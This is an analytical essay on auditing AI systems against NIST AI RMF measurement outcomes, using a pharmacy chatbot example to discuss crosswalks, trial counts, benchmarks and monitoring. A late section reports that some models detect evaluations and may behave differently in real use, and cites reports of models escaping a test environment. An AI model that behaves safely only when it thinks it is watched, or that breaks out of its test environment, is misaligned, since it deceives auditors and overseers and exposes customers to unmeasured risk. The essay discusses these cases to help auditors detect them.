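The pharmacy chain with a medicines chatbot shows what a certificate could contribute. NIST doesn't match the ISO items to the five parts of MEASURE 2.6, so the pairings here are one interpretation.

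| Part of MEASURE 2.6 | Closest ISO items | What a certificate supports | What an auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular evaluation for safety risks | 8.2, B.6.2.4 | The pharmacy has a process for assessing AI risks | Evidence that it evaluated this chatbot, and how often |
| Demonstrated to be safe | B.6.2.4 | It has a process for testing AI systems | The test results |
| Residual risk within tolerance | 8.2 | It compares risks with its own criteria | The tolerance and the measured risk |
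| Able to fail safely | B.6.2.6 | It monitors systems in use | A test that makes the chatbot fail |
| Metrics such as response times | B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 | It monitors systems and keeps logs | The metrics and their values |

Suppose the pharmacy's own tests show that the chatbot gives dangerous answers at five times the rate the company tolerates. Staff record the result, rate the risk as too high and schedule a repair, and a senior manager agrees to keep the chatbot running until then. A certifier could reasonably conclude that the management system is working, since staff found the problem and someone is in charge of it. But the pharmacy does not meet MEASURE 2.6, because the chatbot's risk is above the tolerance.

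The certificate would be stronger evidence for outcomes about management. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and NIST pairs this outcome with the ISO clauses on leadership and management review. An auditor could probably reuse much of the certifier's evidence for that outcome if the certificate covered the relevant part of the company.

### The Secure Controls Framework's ratings

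The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue of controls for use with many laws and standards. Its 2026.2 release has 1,534 controls, according to the framework's *AI & Autonomous Technologies Measurement Approaches*. The framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026) maps the AI RMF to the controls in the earlier 2026.1 release. (The "AT" in the title should be "AI".) It gives each match a strength score and one of the IR 8477 relationships, which is based on the results of carrying out the two matched items.

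Each match has a score of 3, 5, 8 or 10, which IR 8477 does not include. The score adds less here than it seems to, because every "equal" or "subset of" match gets 10. Only "intersects with" matches vary, with scores of 3, 5 or 8.

Counting each subcategory by its closest match gives these totals:

| Function | Equal to a control | Subset of a control | Only intersects with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
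| Govern | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| Map | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| Measure | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Manage | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 25 |

If the crosswalk is taken literally, 47 of the 72 subcategories have at least one control that covers them completely. Coverage is best for the Measure function, although it contains the outcomes that are hardest to audit. One reason is that many of the catalogue's AI controls closely follow NIST's wording. For example, the control matched with MEASURE 2.1 is to document "test sets, metrics and details about the tools used" in testing. Calling the two equal is fair, but the control is no more specific than the subcategory.

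Several other ratings are hard to accept literally:

- MEASURE 2.2, on evaluations involving human subjects, and MEASURE 3.1, on tracking new risks, are both "equal" to control AAT-17. They would then have to be equal to each other, which they clearly aren't.
- MEASURE 2.9 covers explaining, validating and documenting a model. It is "equal" to a control that mentions only validation.
- GOVERN 4.1, on a safety-first mindset, is a "subset of" a control on personnel security. On that rating, a company could achieve the mindset through measures such as background checks.
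- MEASURE 2.5, on validity and reliability, only intersects with two controls. The catalogue has a better match, AAT-10.3, on demonstrating that AI systems are valid and reliable, but the mapping lists it only under the category heading, MEASURE 2.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relationships mainly for documents with relatively few "intersects with" matches. About four-fifths of the roughly 250 matches for the AI RMF subcategories are "intersects with" matches, so this method may not suit the two documents well.

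The closest control to MEASURE 2.6 is AAT-10.4, which the crosswalk labels "intersects with" and scores 8. The control covers demonstrating that a system is safe, that its residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that it can fail safely. "Superset of" would arguably be more accurate, since MEASURE 2.6 contains all of this plus regular evaluation and metrics. Under either label, the control gives an auditor no safety limit beyond the organisation's own risk tolerance.

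### The 2025 and 2026 versions

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (July 2025) gives the same relationships and scores for the four subcategories below, although the text of three of the controls later changed.

| Subcategory | Control | Rating in both versions | Change to the control by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP 4.2, internal risk controls | AAT-02.2 | Equal, 10 | "Cybersecurity & data privacy controls" became "security, compliance and resilience" |
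| MEASURE 2.6, safety | AAT-10.4 | Intersects with, 8 | None |
| MANAGE 1.2, prioritising risks | IAO-05 | Intersects with, 8 | A plan for fixing weaknesses became a record of deficiencies with specified contents |
| MANAGE 1.3, responding to risks | RSK-06.1 | Equal, 10 | Reworded to refer to "risk response actions" |

The unchanged ratings could mean that the edits didn't matter, or that nobody reconsidered the matches. The new IAO-05 specifies minimum contents, including a tracking number and a description of each deficiency, so it is easier to audit than the old one. Its score of 8 doesn't reflect that improvement because the score measures overlap, not testability.

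The catalogue's mappings can also be inconsistent with each other. The July 2025 mapping of the AI RMF rated GOVERN 1.1 as a "subset of" control CPL-01, on legal compliance, with a score of 10. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025), which covers the Generative AI Profile and has the same date, rated the same pair "intersects with" and scored it 5, although the outcome and the control were worded identically in both. If the lower rating is right, the AI RMF mapping contained no control that fully covered GOVERN 1.1.

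### Another mapping with the same total

Adrian Saxton, who drafts AI governance plans for clients, has published his own catalogue of 93 controls. *AI Adoption Controls Framework* defines five levels for each control, with Level 3 as the foundation that every organisation should have. In November 2026, Saxton mapped the catalogue to the AI RMF and found that controls at Level 3 met 47 subcategories directly and 25 in part.

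These are exactly the totals from the Secure Controls Framework's mapping, if "equal" and "subset of" count as full coverage. It would be natural to take this as confirmation, but the two mappings often disagree about which subcategories have full coverage. Here are the first ten in Govern:

| Subcategory | Secure Controls Framework | Saxton | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, legal requirements | Full | Full | Yes |
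| 1.2, trustworthy AI in policies | Full | Partial | No |
| 1.3, level of risk management | Full | Full | Yes |
| 1.4, transparent policies | Full | Full | Yes |
| 1.5, periodic review | Full | Partial | No |
| 1.6, AI inventory | Partial | Full | No |
| 1.7, retiring AI systems | Partial | Full | No |
| 2.1, clear roles | Full | Full | Yes |
| 2.2, training | Partial | Full | No |
| 2.3, executive responsibility | Partial | Full | No |

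Saxton and the Secure Controls Framework agree on only four of the ten subcategories. Cohen's kappa is about −0.36, which is worse than chance, but ten rows are too few to put much weight on that number. In these ten, Saxton alone finds full coverage four times and the Secure Controls Framework alone finds it twice. Since both find full coverage for 47 subcategories overall, the Secure Controls Framework must be alone in finding it at least twice among the other 62.

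Some disagreement is legitimate because the catalogues contain different controls, but the mappers also seem to apply different criteria. For GOVERN 1.6, both catalogues have a control for keeping an inventory of AI systems. Saxton counts his control as meeting the outcome directly, while the Secure Controls Framework rates its own only as "intersects with", with a score of 5, perhaps because NIST also wants the inventory to be properly resourced.

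For GOVERN 1.2, Saxton is stricter than the Secure Controls Framework. He gives only partial credit because none of his controls requires a company to write all the characteristics of trustworthy AI into its policies. In the Secure Controls Framework, two general controls, on secure engineering and on acquiring technology, count as full coverage even though neither mentions trustworthy AI. The framework's control that does list those characteristics scores only a 5.

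A coverage count therefore depends heavily on who made it and what they counted as a match. Someone who counted every pair in NIST's ISO crosswalk as coverage would get 72 out of 72. Saxton drafted his mapping with AI assistance and reviewed it himself the next day, so no independent reviewer had checked his judgements. Scarfone and colleagues recommend having other experts review a sample of any mapping, to reduce individual bias and inconsistency. Having two people map the same catalogue separately would be a better test.

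Saxton's work also contains a real example of two mappings that can't be chained. His control on legal and regulatory obligations, RSK-04, meets GOVERN 1.1 directly, and NIST pairs GOVERN 1.1 with ISO clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation's context. Following both links would suggest that RSK-04 provides evidence for clause 4.1. But in *ISO/IEC 42001*, Saxton (2026) lists two other controls for that clause, not RSK-04, and concludes that they meet it only in part.

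### One set of controls for many rules

Another approach is to design a single set of controls for many rules from the start. Ian Eisenberg, Lucía Gamboa and Eli Sherman of Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, proposed this in *The Unified Control Framework* (2025). They combined a list of AI risks with requirements drawn from regulations, and wrote 42 controls that each address several risks and several requirements. A company would carry out each control once and use the evidence for every requirement it applied to.

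The researchers validated the framework by mapping it to Colorado's 2024 AI Act. This was a worthwhile but limited test. It showed that they could connect their controls to the duties in a real law, but they didn't measure whether outsiders would make the same connections or whether two auditors would agree that a company had carried out a control. A stronger validation would give the 42 controls and an unfamiliar law to several independent mappers and compare their results.

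A shared control can also take a useful threshold from one of the rules it is meant to satisfy. As passed in 2024, the Colorado act required companies using high-risk AI to repeat their impact assessments at least once a year. A control written for both that act and the AI RMF could adopt the annual deadline, which is much easier to test than NIST's "regularly". But because the deadline comes from the act, a company the act doesn't cover would have to choose to adopt it.

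A crosswalk can start from vulnerabilities instead of rules. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), from a non-profit software security organisation, links 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks. A company can use it to look for vulnerabilities that none of its existing controls addresses. A comparison of two standards could miss a vulnerability if neither covers it.

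### Reusing the evidence

Crosswalks are most useful for finding evidence and gaps. For GOVERN 1.5, Saxton notes that his controls include periodic reviews and independent audits but no planned monitoring of the risk management process between audits, so a company using his catalogue knows what to add. This note is more useful than the "partial" rating beside it. The Secure Controls Framework's mapping has no such explanations.

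An auditor who reuses evidence has to check that it concerns the right AI system, version and period, and then test it against the subcategory's own wording. In the pharmacy's case, the auditor could take the chatbot's test report from the ISO file, repeat some of the tests, and compare the rate of dangerous answers with the pharmacy's tolerance. The auditor would then record an exception under MEASURE 2.6, even though the same report had helped the pharmacy earn its certificate.

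## What measurement guidance and test programmes add

An auditor who repeats the pharmacy's tests and compares the result with its tolerance relies on a measurement, and measurements of AI systems can be poor. This affects MEASURE 2.3 to 2.11, the nine subcategories on testing and monitoring the system for qualities such as reliability, safety and fairness. Three of them (MEASURE 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6) call for a company to demonstrate something about its system, so a bad measurement can make the verdict wrong. MEASURE 2.3, for example, calls for performance to be demonstrated in conditions similar to deployment. For most of the others, such as MEASURE 2.11 on fairness, a company only has to evaluate the system and document the results, so better measurement would mainly make those results more useful to readers.

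### How many clean trials support a tolerance

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that an auditor sees no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). An auditor who gets this result can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would give it less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. That is good enough for Company A, which tolerates one dangerous failure in 500 uses, but not for Company B, which tolerates one in 5,000 and would need about 15,000 clean trials. Any failures push the numbers up:

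| Tolerance | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 23,700 | 31,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

The auditor has to choose the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Suppose the auditor plans 15,000 trials for Company B, sees one failure, and extends the test to 23,700, hoping to see no more. Allowing this extension raises the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes from 5% to about 7.6%, and each further extension would raise it again.

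Strict tolerances soon become impractical to test. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to grade an answer, 300,000 answers would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A company could use another AI model to grade the answers, but then someone has to measure how often that model makes mistakes.

The trials also have to be independent. An auditor might reach 3,000 trials by asking 300 questions ten times each. If the chatbot always answers the same question the same way, these count as only 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. If the outcomes of repeated questions have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 545, and the bound is about 1 in 180. An audit report that gives only the total number of trials could therefore overstate the evidence several times over.

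### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

Much AI testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. On 30 January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to running them, with comments due by 31 March. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a final version. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI measurement, still linked to the draft when it published its own guidance on automated evaluations in July.

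The draft has three parts, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through practice by practice:

1. Evaluators define what they want to learn and select benchmarks that fit. For a high-stakes risk, they might look at the system's worst behaviour instead of its average.
2. They design the test, run it and look for bugs. This includes choosing settings such as the number of trials per question, and considering how much the wording of a prompt affects the result.
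3. They analyse the results, estimate the uncertainty, share details of the test, and qualify their claims. They should consider publishing results for each question as well as the total. Releasing transcripts is an "emerging" practice in the draft.

An auditor would benefit most from the second and third parts. With the settings, individual results and transcripts, a second auditor could rerun the pharmacy's test and find out why the scores differed. The draft helps less with validity. The pharmacy might run a benchmark of medical exam questions correctly, even though its customers misspell drug names and forget to mention that the patient is a child. NIST leaves the choice of benchmark to the evaluator and acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

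A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST applied a method called generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The method can estimate "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across a wider population of questions than those in the test. It also separates the sources of variation and, according to NIST's abstract, estimates how difficult each question is.

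Suppose a chatbot gets 90% on a 200-question benchmark and always gives the same answer to the same question. If only those 200 questions matter, its accuracy is exactly 90%. If they are a random sample of the questions customers might ask, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. A company that requires 88% accuracy has shown that the chatbot meets the requirement in the first case but not in the second. MEASURE 2.5 is about a system the company intends to deploy, so the second interpretation is usually right.

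### Accuracy is not reliability

The Princeton researchers mainly criticise the AI 800-2 draft for concentrating on what a model can do and giving too little attention to how reliably it does it. NIST defines a reliable system as one that performs as required "without failure", and a single accuracy score doesn't measure that.

Two AI agents could each complete 90 of 100 tasks in a test but differ in how consistently they fail. One might fail the same ten tasks every time, while the other has a 10% chance of failing any task on any attempt. Over five runs, the first succeeds every time on 90 tasks, while the second does so on only about 59 (0.9^5 = 0.59). A company could keep the first agent away from the ten tasks it can't do, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

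Princeton University based its comment on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran every task five times and carried out more than 500 benchmark runs. Their twelve metrics covered whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with changes such as a reworded request, can predict its own failures, and avoids severe harm when it fails. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary and used a limited set of benchmarks. The models are also at least a year old, so the figures may not describe the systems an auditor would test today. The method is still useful because an auditor testing MEASURE 2.5 can repeat every task five times with any model.

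The study also found that some answer keys in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, were wrong, so an agent could confidently solve a task and still be marked wrong. When the researchers used a subset of tasks without the known errors, nearly all the agents scored better on predicting their own failures. Transcripts also showed that the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds, a pattern the accuracy scores had hidden. An auditor would probably want to read a sample of transcripts for both reasons, even when the company reports its scores honestly.

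### Human graders and the ARIA pilot

Benchmarks with answer keys don't cover most of what people ask a chatbot, so somebody has to judge the answers. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe a NIST pilot that relied heavily on such judgements. Five organisations took part, and their applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary restrictions, or plan trips without inventing facts. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information.

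NIST tested the applications in three ways. Model testing used scripted prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, and in field testing, people made ordinary requests. Annotators then read the conversations and answered questions about them.

According to NIST (2025), seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. Four of the annotators assessed risks, including whether an application had violated its guardrails by releasing prohibited information or withholding permitted information. Of the 741 answers to this question, 25% were yes, 60% were no, and 15% were "unable to determine".

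NIST also published a smaller, "calibrated" set of 267 verdicts, of which 49 (18%) were violations, compared with 29% of the yes-or-no verdicts in the original set. Calibration may have made annotators more lenient, but the two sets may also cover different conversations. The published counts don't show how often two annotators gave the same verdict on the same conversation, so nobody can calculate kappa from them.

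Grading problems would weaken the pharmacy's test too. If its graders notice only 80% of dangerous answers, 3,000 answers without a reported problem support a tolerance of 1 in 800, not 1 in 1,000. The graders may also be unable to decide on 15% of the answers. Leaving out those 450 makes the sample smaller and might remove the most dangerous answers. Counting them all as failures would make almost any system fail. The company and the auditor should agree on how to handle undecided answers before grading begins, preferably by sending them to a second pharmacist.

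NIST combined the annotators' and testers' answers into a risk score called the Contextual Robustness Index, which goes up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The three kinds of testing gave quite different pictures:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
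| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each row, the overall score is the highest of the three scores. This is cautious, but an average would have given the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30. An auditor who ran only scripted tests would have found very little risk in the trip planner and a lot in the meal planner. The scripted test for the meal planner had only eight prompts, and several were follow-ups to earlier ones. Even if a system passed eight independent prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

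These scores can't be used to compare products because, as NIST warns, each application performed a different task. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the scoring method, also does not rank the underlying models because the pilot results don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The pilot does give auditors a good reason to use more than one kind of test. NIST's *Search Publications by* page lists a follow-up manual on planning such evaluations, dated 18 September 2026.

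### A shared platform with secret test data

NIST launched a different programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026 to make comparisons (NIST, 2026). Outside organisations can contribute a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models for testing. NIST keeps the data secret so that developers can't train models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. The same data and scoring apply to every model, and NIST plans to publish the results on a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

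The programme started with three tests and results from a single model. The tests involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas, but hasn't set dates for the phases.

If the platform grows as planned, it could make models easier to compare in a way that most of the other projects can't. For instance, a group of pharmacies could contribute 20,000 real customer questions about medicines, with names removed. Every supplier of chatbot models would then get a score on the same questions, and a pharmacy could compare suppliers before signing a contract.

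An auditor would still have work to do for MEASURE 2.5, because the pharmacy deploys a system that adds its own instructions, product information and safety filters to the model. A model that scored well on the platform might also do worse once the pharmacy had fine-tuned it. NIST's *FAQs* caution that performance on the current tests should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, and that a result is not an endorsement. A "tested by NIST" claim on a company's website would therefore give customers less assurance than they might assume.

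### When a model recognises the test

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report from March, that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in real use. The report lists detecting deceptive behaviour as an unsolved monitoring problem. It doesn't estimate how often models recognise tests, and its evidence comes from earlier studies.

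Suppose a chatbot recognises 90% of the auditor's 3,000 trials as tests and answers all of those safely. In the other 10%, and with real customers, it gives a dangerous answer once in 500 questions. Only 300 trials then measure its normal behaviour, and there is about a 55% chance that all 300 answers are safe. If they are, the auditor would report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, although the rate for customers is 1 in 500. If the chatbot recognised every trial as a test, adding more trials wouldn't reveal the problem.

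Models can also interfere with a test more directly. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* says AITE launched shortly after reports that OpenAI models had escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An auditor relying on a developer's scores might therefore need to check whether the model could reach the answers or the scoring software.

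The best remedy is probably to make the test as close to ordinary use as possible. The auditor could replay real customer questions, including their typing errors, through the interface customers use. Comparing the test results with a random sample of live conversations would also help. If the chatbot is noticeably more careful in the test, the auditor should give the live sample more weight. The auditor doesn't need proof that the model recognised the test to do this, since ordinary differences between test questions and real ones would be just as good a reason.

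### Monitoring after deployment

Looking at live conversations is a form of monitoring, the subject of MEASURE 2.4. The report by Rao and colleagues is NIST AI 800-4, and unlike the benchmark guide it is final. It is a survey of problems, however, and not a set of instructions. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. The researchers sorted what they found into six kinds of monitoring:

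- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: how people interact with the system, and whether its output is clear and of good quality.
- Security: whether it can withstand attacks and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and other rules.
- Large-scale impacts: what wider effects it has on people.

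The list gives companies and auditors a shared vocabulary, and an auditor could use it to look for something a company has forgotten to monitor. But workshop participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring methods, and often no correct answers to compare with a system's live output. They also raised the need for baselines and for thresholds at which a deviation should trigger action. NIST recorded these problems without solving them. The workshops show what practitioners found difficult, but not how common each difficulty is.

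One participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" For the AI RMF, a workable answer is that the company monitors its system continually and keeps the results, while an auditor independently tests whether that monitoring would catch a problem. The auditor might add ten answers known to be dangerous to the batch the graders receive and count how many the graders find.

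Monitoring has the same statistical limits as testing. If the pharmacy grades 500 random live answers a week, one clean week supports a bound of only 1 in 167. Six clean weeks give it 3,000 answers, enough to support 1 in 1,000. But if the supplier replaces the model every four weeks, the pharmacy never collects more than 2,000 answers from any version, enough for only about 1 in 670. To reach 1 in 1,000, it would have to grade more answers each week, accept updates less often, or argue that the versions are similar enough to combine their results.

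### What a mathematical proof means for a dated opinion

Even a system that nobody changes may not stay secure. NIST (2026) announced on 9 June that a mathematical proof supports moving AI systems to continuous security monitoring and updating. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms capable of ordinary arithmetic, and simple enough for a mechanical procedure to list, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves others unprovable.

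The natural counterpart in security is that any fixed set of safeguards will leave some gap, and patching that gap will leave another. On that interpretation, an auditor could still test whether a chatbot resisted 5,000 attempted attacks on 30 June, but couldn't conclude that it would resist every attack on 1 July, even if the software was unchanged.

This limits auditing less than it may seem to, because an examination gives reasonable assurance, not certainty, and a proof that gaps exist doesn't show how soon somebody will find one. But it does make an opinion dated to a single day a weak basis for trusting a system's security months later. For MEASURE 2.7, an opinion that the company found and fixed new weaknesses promptly throughout a year would be more useful. The auditor could look at every weakness reported in that period and measure how long the company took to respond. A clean accuracy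 test, by contrast, remains good evidence as long as the system is unchanged and customers keep asking similar questions.

### Designing an evaluation with TEVV-Athlon

NIST's most recent draft combines several kinds of test in one plan. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced the draft, NIST AI 200-2, on 7 August, with comments due by 6 October. No final version appears to exist yet. An organisation uses the framework to build its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. In it, "Events" and "Tools" test the system and produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

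Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. For the pharmacy's chatbot, they might look like this on one reading of NIST's terms:

| Stage | What the pharmacy might do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Decide that it needs to know whether the chatbot gives safe advice on doses |
| Define and construct | Choose Blocks (correct dose, referral to a pharmacist), Events (scripted questions, red-teaming, a trial with customers) and Tools (a grading form, software that searches the logs) |
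| Apply and measure | Run the Events and collect the data |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Interpret the results together, including any that conflict |

This helps with validity, because the pharmacy has to connect each test to something it wants to know. It would also give an auditor a definite plan to examine. If the objective covers doses for children but no Event includes a child, the auditor can find that gap without specialised knowledge of AI.

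NIST does not provide a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, considers this a strength. He worries that companies will turn the framework into another checklist, and he points to its discussion of Goodhart's Law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. A supplier that optimises its chatbot for the pharmacy's 300 scripted questions may improve the score without making customers safer.

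Marks is right that managers need an evaluation that fits their own decision, but a customer comparing two pharmacies needs comparable results. Each pharmacy could build a sensible TEVV-Athlon with different Events and Blocks, and their results might not be comparable. A partial solution would be for pharmacies to agree on a few shared Events, change the questions regularly so that suppliers can't train for them, and decide the rest of their plans individually.

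### Documentation and a planned testing standard

Auditors also need to know what a company tested and which version of the system it used. In July 2026, NIST released a draft, "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation", according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US standards work. The draft has templates for describing datasets and models consistently. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a later version to a standards body, which may turn it into a voluntary standard.

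A common template could make MEASURE 2.1, on documenting tests, easier to grade. Two auditors who disagree about whether one line is enough detail could settle it by checking whether the company completed each field. The pharmacy could also compare a supplier's model with a rival's without having to interpret two unrelated formats. But a completed template is only the supplier's account of its own product, so the auditor would have to check a sample of the entries against test logs.

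The same NIST project plans a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines the standard, with comments due by 12 September 2025. ANSI described the documentation templates as the first document released by the project, so the draft text of the testing standard had apparently not been released by the end of July 2026. NIST intends to submit that draft to the US committee that takes part in ISO and IEC work on AI. The usual standards process would then determine its contents, and NIST would have no more influence than any other contributor.

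The outline distinguishes two terms that companies often confuse. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification, and validation whether it meets the needs of a particular use. A supplier that promises a pharmacy chatbot will answer in under three seconds and cite the correct leaflet can verify both claims in its own laboratory. But it can't validate the chatbot without knowing who the pharmacy's customers are and what they ask. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a supplier's verification report as sufficient evidence that a system is "valid" under MEASURE 2.5.

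According to NIST's outline, evaluation results are generally time-bound, many findings will be probabilistic, and evaluators can't turn some objectives into testable criteria. Some characteristics can't be evaluated with the rigour that "high assurance engagements" require. The planned standard won't prescribe methods because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly. It could give auditors common terms and a better way to explain their results, but they would still have to choose the tests.

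### Good evidence still needs a threshold

Suppose the pharmacy draws 20,000 real questions at random, two pharmacists grade every answer, and the chatbot behaves the same way in the test as with customers. The pharmacists find 15 dangerous answers, a rate of about 1 in 1,330. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1 in 2,400 to 1 in 810.

| Tolerance | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | The chatbot is within the limit |
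| 1 in 1,000 | The best estimate is within the limit, but the true rate may not be |
| 1 in 5,000 | The chatbot exceeds the limit |

Asking more questions could settle the middle case, but it wouldn't establish which row the pharmacy should use. It also wouldn't establish whether the pharmacy should have to prove that the rate is below the limit or may rely on the best estimate, and the verdict in the middle case depends on which standard applies.

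Measurements can still help the pharmacy choose a limit. If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, a rate of 1 in 1,330 means about 75 dangerous answers. The pharmacy could grade its telephone staff in the same way to see whether they make more or fewer errors. It could also count how many of the 75 customers were likely to come to serious harm, and how many people got useful advice at night when no pharmacist was available. Reasonable people could agree on all these figures and still set different limits, and under MEASURE 2.6 the pharmacy sets the limit itself, however good its tests are.
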